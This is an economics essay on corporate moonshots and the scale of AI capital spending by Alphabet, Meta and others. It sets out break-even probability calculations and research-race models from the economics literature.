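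There is reason to treat Teller's estimates with caution. In the same interview, he presented Loon as likely to bring in a good deal of money, and Alphabet closed it six years later. His claim that the laboratory covered its costs may well be true, but it is an unaudited estimate, and as the laboratory's head he had the most to gain from it.

In 2016 Teller told *IEEE Spectrum* that X's product was "producing new Alphabet entities". Brain never became a separate Alphabet entity, but made money by improving products that Google already sold. Waymo had to build a new business and is still raising billions of dollars to do it.

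### Buying AI research: DNNresearch and DeepMind

Google also acquired AI expertise by buying companies. In March 2013 it bought DNNresearch, which had three people and no products, for a reported $44 million. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had founded the company with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, after their neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hinton worked at Google for ten years. Sutskever gained experience there but left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, a future rival, as its chief scientist.

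Google made a larger purchase in January 2014, when it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build general AI, for a sum that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind's British accounts show losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, when its parent also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, on revenue of £826 million. That revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what Alphabet chose to pay its own subsidiary. Neither the losses nor the profit is a good measure of what the research was worth.

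Some of the value went to people outside Alphabet. Two DeepMind researchers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind released the predictions for free, which helped biologists everywhere but earned little directly. Alphabet's main return came later. In April 2023, after DeepMind's founders had failed to win more independence, Google merged the laboratory with Brain to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models now used across Google's products.

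Alphabet could afford to wait nine years because DeepMind cost it relatively little. The laboratory's combined losses for 2018 and 2019 equaled about 2% of Alphabet's operating income in those years. Shareholders would hardly have noticed if it had never produced anything useful. Alphabet began spending on a company-wide scale only after the research had shown promise.

Other Bets no longer includes that spending, although AI is now Alphabet's largest bet. Alphabet took DeepMind out of the segment in 2023 and now counts shared work on general AI models among the Alphabet-level costs in the table. Those costs also include fines, philanthropy and administration, so they don't measure AI research alone, but they reached $16.8 billion in 2025, more than twice the loss in Other Bets.

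### Reality Labs and Apple's car

Meta has spent more on one division, Reality Labs, than Alphabet has on all its Other Bets. Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost about $84 billion on roughly $12 billion of revenue from 2020 to 2025, according to Meta's annual reports. The loss grew every year, from $6.6 billion in 2020 to $19.2 billion in 2025, when it equaled almost a fifth of the operating profit from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps.

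In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff, closed several game studios, and shifted money from virtual reality to AI glasses and other wearable devices. Its spending on AI infrastructure was rising steeply at the same time. Some of the earlier work was useful, because the glasses draw on the same research in displays and sensors and have sold in the millions. But Meta's accounts so far show no return close to $84 billion.

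Reality Labs shows that a firm can afford a moonshot and still handle it badly. Meta remained very profitable throughout, so the losses never threatened its survival. But its share price fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022, partly because investors disliked the spending on Reality Labs. The division's products also depended on a single assumption, that people would want to spend much of their time wearing them. Meta made little use of its option to stop or shrink the project, and kept increasing its spending for years while sales stayed at around $2 billion.

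Apple's attempt to build a car cost less, but the company never showed a product to the public. It began the project in 2014, changed its mind several times about whether the car should drive itself, and cancelled it in February 2024. *The New York Times* put the cost at more than $10 billion, but Apple never reported the project separately, so there is no official figure. Apple moved many of the roughly 2,000 people involved to work on generative AI, and some of the engineering may have helped its other products.

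Apple spent $10 billion on the project over ten years, or about $1 billion a year, and earned $97 billion in 2023 alone. Its main business carried on as before. Setting conditions in advance for cancelling the project might have saved several billion dollars, but the project was never large enough to endanger the company.

### When the payer isn't the one who profits

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which opened in 1970, is the standard example of a laboratory that enriched other companies. Its researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, in 1973, and invented Ethernet, which connects computers in an office. Xerox's commercial version of the Alto was expensive and sold poorly. Apple's engineers visited PARC in 1979 and used similar ideas in the Macintosh. Two PARC researchers left in 1982 to found Adobe, one of the few big winners among the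 start-ups that Scherer and colleagues followed.

However, Xerox profited from one of PARC's inventions, the laser printer, which historians of the laboratory generally think earned the company far more than PARC cost. Xerox already sold copiers to offices, so it had the factories, sales staff and customers for a machine that printed pages, but none of these for personal computers. Google Brain's early work similarly paid off by improving Google's existing advertising and search businesses.

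The transformer is a more recent case. It is a neural network design in which each word in a passage can draw directly on every other word, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published it in June 2017. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later and then for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world. Google had used transformers to improve Search since 2019 but had not released a comparable chatbot.

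All eight researchers eventually left Google, and several of them started AI companies. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from one of these companies, Character.AI, and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer. That is several times what Google paid for DeepMind.

The transformer research probably repaid its modest cost to Google many times over. Google uses the transformer in nearly all of its AI products and has benefited from outsiders' improvements to the published design. But it gave up a head start, and a firm that expects to earn its money from being first should worry about how long a lead in AI research lasts. This is much less of a problem for society, because PARC and the transformer were excellent uses of money for the public, whoever ended up with the profits.

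### Survivors, secrecy and timing

People remember the moonshots that worked, and this survivorship bias makes the odds look better than they were. Waymo is now a famous success, but General Motors also had a robotaxi company, Cruise. In early 2021 investors valued Cruise at $30 billion, about what analysts thought Waymo was worth, so the valuations gave little reason to prefer one company to the other. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

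Many failures never become public. In Popular Science's *Google [X]’s Astro Teller Sees The Future* (2015), Teller mentions an unannounced project that some 20 people had worked on for more than two years, and declines to say what it was. Without a list of such projects, outsiders can't calculate X's success rate. People also remember the closure of a famous project such as Loon better than the quiet transfer of a useful technology into Google Maps, which biases them toward underestimating X's success.

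The verdict also depends heavily on when it is made. By the end of 2021, Other Bets had lost about $28 billion since 2015, and Waymo, partly owned by outside investors, was worth perhaps $30 billion, so the whole programme looked like a poor investment. Five years later it looks like a reasonable one, almost entirely because Waymo's valuation has quadrupled. With payoffs this skewed, one success is weak evidence that Alphabet chose its projects well.

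Alphabet's accounts also make the results of its moonshots hard to judge. When Google absorbs a successful project, the project's earnings are reported as part of Google's, while its early losses stay in the past results of the Other Bets segment. This makes the segment look worse than it was. Spin-offs can make it look better, because a struggling company's future losses are left out once Alphabet gives up control. Alphabet now holds a minority stake in Verily, a health company that came out of X and used to be an Other Bet.

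### From contained moonshots to company-scale bets

The case for contained moonshots holds even if one rejects Waymo's valuation. Alphabet put about 5% of its operating income into Other Bets, and it could have lost all of that money and remained one of the most profitable companies in the world. Its most important AI investments were also small at the start. Brain began with a handful of researchers, DNNresearch cost tens of millions of dollars, and DeepMind cost less than $1 billion. Much of their option value came from Google's ability to spend more on each after seeing some results. The record supports many such bets by a very profitable firm, provided it stops the bad ones sooner than Meta did. It doesn't show that the average moonshot makes money, since one or two successes account for most of the value.

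Current AI spending is much larger. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was about as much as Other Bets lost in eleven years, though the assets it buys keep some value. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of the company's trillion dollars of commitments extend past 2031. Alphabet closed Loon without lasting effect on its finances, but it cannot leave those contracts in the same way.

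The better comparisons are with firms that staked much of their future on one programme, and these are few and varied. IBM spent about $5 billion in the 1960s on a new family of computers, the System/360, when its annual revenue was little over $3 billion. The machines dominated the industry for years. Rolls-Royce spent so much developing the RB211 jet engine that it went bankrupt in 1971, before the engine could make money, and the British government nationalised it. The engine later sold very well, and its descendants still power airliners.

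## Is spending too little on AI a greater danger than spending too much?

The executives with the largest AI budgets admit that they may be wasting money, but they keep spending because they think a firm that builds too little could lose far more than one that builds too much. Their reasoning is based on the size of each possible loss, but a firm also needs to know how likely each one is.

### What Pichai and Zuckerberg argue

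In July 2024, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might have too many data centres by the following year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He reasoned that AI cuts across Search, YouTube and Cloud, so a firm that falls behind in AI falls behind in all of them. He added that if Google overbuilt, it could use the machines for other work, because they were "widely useful" and had "long useful lives".

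The bet was much smaller then. Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was $13 billion, its free cash flow was $13.5 billion, and it held $101 billion in cash and securities. Its quarterly capital expenditure has since almost quadrupled.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence proved possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, Meta would be unprepared for what he expected to be the most valuable technology in history. The next month he told investors that Meta's existing business could use spare machines and that other companies had asked to buy computing from the company. At worst, he said, Meta would slow construction while its needs grew to match what it had built.

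Pichai can now point to results. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) reported 82% growth in Cloud revenue and said that AI investments were "redefining what's possible across every part of our business". Zuckerberg's recent statements are less consistent. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told staff in July that AI agents had not progressed as fast as expected. In October he said that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him it would work. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had told him it was not at all clear that it would, and his finance chief had warned about the cost of failure. About a week later, Gerut quoted him as saying, "Our investments are paying off".

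Zuckerberg's admission doesn't refute the argument, because a firm can sensibly take a bet it expects to lose if the possible gain is large enough.

### What chance of success would justify the spending?

Let p be the chance that the investment succeeds, L the firm's net gain from success compared with not investing, and C its loss if the investment fails. L includes any business the firm would otherwise have lost to rivals, which is the danger Pichai had in mind. C covers only the firm's own money, not any harm that AI does to other people. Investing has the better average result when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/(L + C).

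Suppose C is $150 billion, slightly more than Meta expects to spend in 2026, and L is $1 trillion. The threshold is 13%, so the firm should invest even if it thinks failure is five times as likely as success. If rivals share the market and L is only $250 billion, the threshold rises to 37.5%.

Suppose that success also comes late, and the firm has to buy another $150 billion of equipment before it arrives. Failure then costs $300 billion, the second purchase reduces L to $100 billion, and the threshold is 75%, even though the firm's view of whether the technology will eventually work has not changed.

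These sums are illustrations, because nobody has a reliable figure for L. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses investment data to build scenarios that fit the wide range of industry forecasts. In these scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and its share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%. L could therefore vary several-fold, even before considering which firm would receive it. The paper's model also implies that the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets will rise by about 3 percentage points, which makes distant profits worth less today.

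### Could the firm use or rent out spare capacity?

Pichai's point about spare capacity implies a lower C. If the firm could recover half of its $150 billion by renting out or reusing the machines, the threshold in the shared market would fall from 37.5% to 23%. But rents would probably fall across the industry at the same time. If the firm recovered only a quarter of its money, the threshold would be 31%.

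Some firms are better placed to do this than others. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft already rent out computing on a huge scale. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it would mostly have to find uses for the machines in its own products or build a rental business during a slump.

Saving the machines for later makes sense only if they will still be worth running. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, puts computing equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. The study's March 2026 draft compares leasing AI chips with leasing aircraft, and warns that chips have a shorter economic life and a much greater risk of becoming obsolete. The excess optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s remained usable for decades, and internet traffic eventually filled much of it. A chip bought in 2026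 might still run in 2036, but newer chips would probably do the same work with far less electricity.

Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful differ. In 2025, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic. Around the same time, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said customers had booked all of its A100s, a model from 2020. Old chips keep their value while computing is scarce, so the companies' estimates look reasonable for now. But they would probably prove too long in a glut, which is when a firm would need to reuse its chips.

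### When would the payoff come?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more years than a chip lasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

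The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Patel and Erdil were predicting different events, and neither predicted profits. A firm could earn a great deal from AI that falls well short of full automation.

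Chips bought in 2026 will probably still be in use if a large payoff arrives by 2030, but if it arrives in 2040, a firm that replaces its chips every five or six years will have to buy chips three times. In the shared market, success is worth $400 billion before costs. Three purchases at $150 billion each would cost $450 billion, so the firm would lose money even if success were certain.

Delay also reduces the value of the gain. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1,000 billion received at the end of 2040 is worth about $263 billion at the end of 2026. A delay that long weakens the underinvestment argument almost as much as sharing the market with rivals does.

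Zuckerberg compared building now with building too slowly, but a firm can also wait on purpose. If success comes only after the first chips have worn out, a firm that skipped them and bought only the second set would gain $250 billion instead of $100 billion. It would still need to start early on the slowest parts, such as grid connections and permits, which can take several years according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. A firm could prepare the buildings and power first and buy most of the chips later. The main risks are that it would be at the back of the queue for chips and that its researchers would have fewer machines for experiments in the meantime.

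The 75% threshold assumes that the firm commits to both purchases at the start and earns nothing while it waits. If the firm will know before the second purchase whether success is coming, it can limit its loss to $150 billion, and the threshold drops to 60%. The first set of chips can also earn money. If cloud customers paid enough to cover the full cost of those chips, the threshold would fall to 37.5%, the same as with no delay.

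| Case | C ($bn) | L ($bn) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm keeps a very large gain | 150 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Rivals share the market | 150 | 250 | 37.5% |
| Shared market, half the money recovered after failure | 75 | 250 | 23% |
| Shared market, second purchase needed | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Second purchase needed, but the firm can stop first | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| Second purchase needed, but customers pay for the first | 150 | 250 | 37.5% |

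### Who would keep the gain?

On the call where he warned against underinvesting, Pichai also said that AI models were "converging towards a sort of base capabilities", and that the next step was to build products on top of them. If several firms have similar models, competition passes much of the gain to their customers, which would be good for society but reduces L.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this pressure. The best of them are Chinese. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed models on average. At the end of that year, DeepSeek charged $0.42 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output from its V3.2 model, while Anthropic charged $25 for the same amount from its more capable Claude Opus 4.5.

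Cheaper models have not taken most of the revenue so far. *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's revenue had only just reached $1 billion in September 2026. Combined annual revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was around $100 billion. This comparison understates the effect of open-weight models, because other companies can run them without paying DeepSeek, and their availability may hold down everyone's prices. Still, many customers evidently pay a large premium for a model that is a few months ahead. A leading firm can probably keep a substantial part of the gain, but only if it stays ahead.

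It is unclear how much a larger computing budget helps a firm stay ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to the recent growth in capabilities than extra computing has. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and public estimates of the computing behind them have typically been too high. Ideas spread through publications and departing staff, as the transformer did, so a firm whose lead relies on algorithms may struggle to keep it.

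Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need machines to test new algorithms, and a firm needs many more to serve customers. Both needs are reasons to spend heavily on computing, but because so many of the machines serve customers, the size of a firm's data centres is a poor guide to the quality of its next model.

A firm that spends less can also buy access to another company's model. Apple, whose capital spending is a small fraction of the others', agreed in January 2026 to build its AI features on Google's Gemini. L measures the gain over not investing, so it shrinks if a firm can protect its existing business with a licence. But the firm would then depend on a supplier that might raise its prices or become a competitor.

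### Is the argument a version of Pascal's wager?

A company can defend almost any budget by assuming an enormous L. If L were $10,000 billion, a $150 billion investment would need only a 1.5% chance of success. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly for belief in God, reasoning that an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small the chance of receiving it.

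In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes raising ordinary business worries, such as high running costs and cheap competitors, with current and former OpenAI staff. They answered that none of this mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith replies that this is Pascal's wager and not a business model. The wager depends on a "machine god" appearing suddenly and giving its owner a permanent victory, even over a rival one day behind.

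Such a prize is a poor guide to how much to spend, because when L is large enough, the threshold is close to zero for every firm and every budget. If only one firm can win, the firms' chances of winning also can't add up to more than 100%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of six firms, the four largest spenders plus OpenAI and Anthropic, wins a $1,000 billion prize in time. Their average chance is 10%, below the 13% threshold, so on average they are overspending, even if each believes it is the exception.

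Smith doubted that investors such as Amazon and Microsoft were counting on a machine god. Pichai's argument doesn't depend on one either, because better AI can protect Search and bring in cloud customers without any sudden breakthrough. The objection is stronger against Zuckerberg's 2025 argument, which depends on when superintelligence arrives. Smith wrote in January 2026 that nothing seen so far suggested godlike AI might arrive overnight. The year's progress has made a rapid advance easier to imagine, but such an advance would justify an enormous L only if it gave one firm a lasting lead.

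### How does this compare with railways and electrification?

In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, American investment in AI infrastructure totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than in the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. The study puts railway investment at 2.24% from 1870 to 1890 and telecoms investment at 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Parekh, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, puts electrification at about 0.5%.

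The historical figures are rough. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that they are calculated on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. His March draft put electrification at 1.1%, about twice the later figure. The AI figure is mostly a forecast. Parekh cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will be close to 2% of GDP in 2026, roughly the railway level.

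Railways also show how a technology can succeed while many of its investors lose money. By the mid-1890s, companies owning about a quarter of American track were in receivership, but the trains kept running. The p in the formula is therefore the chance that the firm profits, which may be much lower than the chance that the technology works. Track lasted for decades, so a new owner could buy it cheaply and wait for traffic to grow. The buyer of a bankrupt data centre would get a building and a power connection that might last as long, but the chips would soon need replacing.

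### How much have the firms borrowed and promised?

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the four largest spenders and Oracle will together spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, for the first time. The largest technology firms first did so in a single quarter in the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog. They have borrowed the rest. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the largest data-centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024.

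Besides bonds, Alphabet's exposure includes contracted future spending. According to Dina, this was $811 billion at the end of June 2026, about $500 billion more than three months earlier. By the October call it was $924 billion. The option to stop before a second round of purchases lowered the threshold from 75% to 60%, but these contracts weaken that option.

Meta has published no comparable total, but Dina cites a Nikkei study that puts its off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion. Outside ownership of Meta's Louisiana data centre limits the amount the company must raise itself, but Meta has guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks such structures move risk around without removing it, and make it harder to see who would bear a loss.

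The equipment will also reduce profits for years through depreciation, the annual charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life. A Warwick Business School article projects depreciation of roughly $400 billion a year by 2030, more than the combined 2025 profits of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The article doesn't give a source for this figure, but it is plausible. If the four firms keep spending about $730 billion a year, put two-thirds into equipment and spread its cost over five and a half years, depreciation on the equipment alone would exceed $400 billion by 2030.

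Some of the firms' future revenue depends on customers they are financing. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future business. Stan reports that large cloud companies led the investors, that the money went to financially weaker AI firms, and that a handful of those firms account for most of the financing and the promises.

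The IMF calls the danger in these deals "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investment loses value at the same time as the income connected to it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory that promises to buy $40 billion of its computing. If the laboratory runs out of money, the cloud company loses both its stake and the promised sales, and has to find another customer for the machines. If the laboratory does well, the company gains on both. The deal therefore widens the range of possible results for a firm that is already heavily exposed to AI.

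Official warnings have become stronger during 2026. In January, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) described the risks to financial stability as moderate but noted that the boom depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. In October, the IMF named an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to financial markets. In late November, Reuters reported a warning from the Bank of England in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

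None of these institutions has predicted that Alphabet or Microsoft will fail. The IMF sees some smaller AI firms as more vulnerable, such as specialised companies that rent out chips, because they carry more debt and earn less. If these firms collapsed, the large firms would lose customers and face lower rents. Lenders and savers who had no say in the spending would also lose money, and the large firms don't count those losses in C.

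### Are customers paying enough?

Revenue so far supports Pichai's view. Google Cloud brought in $10.3 billion in the second quarter of 2024, the quarter he was discussing, which was 29% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, it brought in about three times that amount, more than double its revenue a year earlier. The glut that Sandler asked about didn't happen in 2025, and Microsoft was still short of capacity in October 2026. A firm that had held back on spending in 2024 would have missed a lot of business.

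Repaying the rest of the programme would take much more revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI companies would have to earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to give investors the return they expect (Reuters, reproduced in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout*, 2026). Revenue would have to grow by about 80% a year from the roughly $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic. That starting point leaves out what the large firms earn from AI in their own products. But much of the growth in cloud revenue comes from AI companies' spending on computing, so adding all of it would count some money twice.

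OpenAI's growth may already have slowed. In December 2026 Fortune relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend. But six years of 80% growth leave little room for long pauses, and the cloud companies' plans rest partly on promises from customers such as OpenAI.

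Van Nieuwerburgh says financial distress is not necessarily imminent and that strong demand could support the planned construction. Developers would also build less if revenue fell short of expectations. His central scenario already assumes that they never complete 227 gigawatts of planned capacity, which is more than the 183 gigawatts he expects them to open by 2032.

### How much more should a firm spend?

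Pichai makes a convincing case against spending nothing. A firm with Google's products would take a serious risk by staying out of AI, and its cloud customers already pay for much of what it builds. But the large firms are deciding how much more to spend, and for that decision p should be how much the extra money raises the chance of success.

Suppose a firm that has committed $150 billion is considering another $50 billion, which would be worthless if the bet failed. In the shared market, where success is worth $400 billion before costs, the extra money must raise the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points to break even. If one firm kept a gain worth $1,150 billion before costs, the extra money would still have to add more than 4 points. Neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg has published an estimate of how much extra spending would raise the chance of success. Kaplan's account of algorithmic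 progress suggests that extra computing may raise a firm's chances only modestly once it already has a great deal, though nobody has measured the effect.

Capacity that reliable customers have already agreed to rent doesn't have to meet this test, because it can pay for itself without a breakthrough. Alphabet added about $500 billion of commitments in a single quarter, and whether that was sound depended mainly on how much of the capacity such customers had ordered. The danger of underinvesting could have justified half or twice that amount equally well.

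## Does competition push firms towards riskier research or towards the same bet?

How much an extra $50 billion raises a firm's chances depends partly on what its rivals do. Economic models of research races predict that a firm that is behind will take bigger risks than the leader and try a different method. But Meta, the clearest recent case of a large firm in that position, mostly spent more on the same kind of AI as its rivals. That can be sensible for the firm and still leave the industry with too little variety of approaches. These commercial effects would exist even if AI could do no harm.

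### Why a firm that is behind takes more risk

Suppose two firms are competing for a $100 billion market, and the value of each firm's position depends on how many steps it is ahead or behind.

| Position | Two behind | One behind | Level | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value ($bn) | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

A firm one step behind has a position worth $20 billion. A risky project that is equally likely to bring it level or put it another step behind would raise the average value to $30 billion, so the firm should take the risk. For a firm one step ahead, the same gamble would reduce the average value from $80 billion to $70 billion, so it should not take the risk.

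A firm that is behind gains more value from catching up by a step than it loses from falling back by one, so its value function, which relates position to value, is convex. The leader's is concave because it loses more from a step back than it gains from a step forward. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, much as a losing sports team takes risks because it has little to lose.

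The curvature follows from how long a lead lasts. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), a firm's value v(s) at a lead of s steps is an average of its present and future profits. If both research methods are equally good, then

v(s) − ½[v(s − 1) + v(s + 1)] = (1 − δ)/(2φδ) × [p(s) − v(s)]

where p(s) is the current profit, δ is the weight on the next period, and φ is the chance that the lead grows by a step, which equals the chance that it shrinks by one. The left side is positive when the function is concave. The right side is positive when a firm earns more now than it can expect on average, which is true of a firm with a big lead because it could lose that lead. A firm far behind earns less now than it can expect on average, so its function is convex.

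Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, study a race between two firms whose choices change the variance of the gap between them but not its average. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant.

This can happen if two evenly matched firms would compete away much of their profit. If being level were worth only $30 billion to each firm in the example, a gamble between being one step ahead and one step behind would be worth $50 billion on average, and both would want to take it. This may describe AI better than the first version, because similar models put downward pressure on prices.

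### Why it avoids the leader's method

A firm that is behind also has a reason to choose a different research path from the leader, even if that path is no riskier in itself. Suppose the two firms each choose between research paths A and B in every period. Path A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4, and each success moves a firm forward by one step. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, but results on different paths are independent.

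If the laggard copies the leader on A, it never closes the gap. If it chooses B, it closes the gap by one step when B succeeds and A fails, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It falls a further step behind when A succeeds and B fails, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. On average the gap grows by 0.1 steps. But with the values in the table, a laggard one step behind gains $30 billion from catching up and loses only $10 billion from falling another step behind. Its position is therefore worth $23 billion if it chooses B, compared with $20 billion if it chooses A.

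The leader would lose the same $3 billion, so it would prefer to follow the laggard onto B and keep the gap as it is. The laggard would then do better on A. This table shows the value of the laggard's position in each case, in billions of dollars.

| | Leader on A | Leader on B |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard on A | 20 | 27 |
| Laggard on B | 23 | 20 |

Each firm chooses at random because its rival could exploit a predictable choice. The leader picks A, the better path, 70% of the time and the laggard picks it 30% of the time, so the lead grows by an average of 0.04 steps per period. Cabral proves that the same tendency holds in races where the leader is far enough ahead and the two paths have nearly equal chances of success.

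A single attempt on path B has a lower average result than one on path A and slightly less variance, so B is not a gamble in the usual sense. The laggard accepts the worse path only because B's results are independent of the leader's.

If A is much better than B, both firms choose A. In this example, that happens once B's chance of success falls below 25%. A firm that copies the leader may therefore have stopped trying to catch up, or it may believe that the alternatives are poor.

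### Do markets choose too much risk or too little variety?

The best choice for the firms may not be the best for everyone else. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two firms pursuing the same kind of discovery. Society benefits only from the better result, whichever firm produces it, but the winning firm takes the whole reward.

Dasgupta and Maskin find that firms in this position choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two firms start level and compete once for a prize of $100 billion, which they split equally if both succeed. Path A still has a 50% chance, but B now has a 30% chance. With both firms on A, each expects $25 billion. A firm that moved to B would expect only $22.5 billion, so both stay on A. The chance that anyone succeeds is then 50%, compared with 65% if the firms took different paths. Moving would benefit society and the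 rival, which would win alone more often, but it would reduce the moving firm's expected winnings.

If the two paths were equally likely to succeed, each firm would gain by choosing a different one from its rival, and this would not conflict with society's interest. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, similarly find that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself. Firms' choices become too similar when the unusual path costs more or is less likely to succeed, as is normal for a moonshot.

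The winner-takes-all reward can also lead to too much risk. In one of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, a firm has a project equally likely to produce any quality between 4 and 5, and its rival switches from an identical project to one with a range of 3 to 6. If each unit of quality is worth $1 billion, the switch raises the rival's expected reward by about $0.28 billion. But it lowers the first firm's expected reward by $0.06 billion, so society gains only $0.22 billion. If the wider project cost an extra $0.25 billion, the rival would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

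Whether this generalises depends on how the possible outcomes are distributed. Dasgupta and Maskin's result holds only if very good outcomes are not too much rarer than moderately good ones. That condition fails if a project's possible results are as skewed as the payoffs that Scherer and colleagues measured. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee also find that the direction of the bias depends on skewness and on how much firms dislike risk. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, de Meza and Klette (1986) find that when the time to invention in a patent race is distributed symmetrically, the research firms choose can't be safer than society would want, and may be riskier.

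The case that competition makes firms' research too similar is a little stronger, but it also has exceptions. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) finds that competing firms put too many resources into the most rewarding research problems and tackle them too soon. But Letina's *The road not taken* (2016) finds that tougher competition between the finished products reduces duplicated research and increases variety. The two-firm example shows why. If two winners would undercut each other until neither made a profit, a firm on A would earn nothing from a joint success and would prefer B, however poor B's chances.

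### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can make firms delay research as well as hurry it. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each start a research project aimed at the same patent. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, discovery comes at random, and a firm can't reverse its decision to start.

A single firm would wait to start research until the patent was valuable enough to justify giving up the option to delay. A firm with a rival has a reason to start sooner, because the rival might make the discovery first. But once one firm starts, waiting becomes less attractive to the other, which may start at once. The first firm then faces an expensive race instead of gaining a head start. If both firms foresee this, they may wait longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who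 stay in a pack until someone breaks away and everyone sprints. Under other conditions, one firm starts early and the other follows later, so the model doesn't predict delay in every industry.

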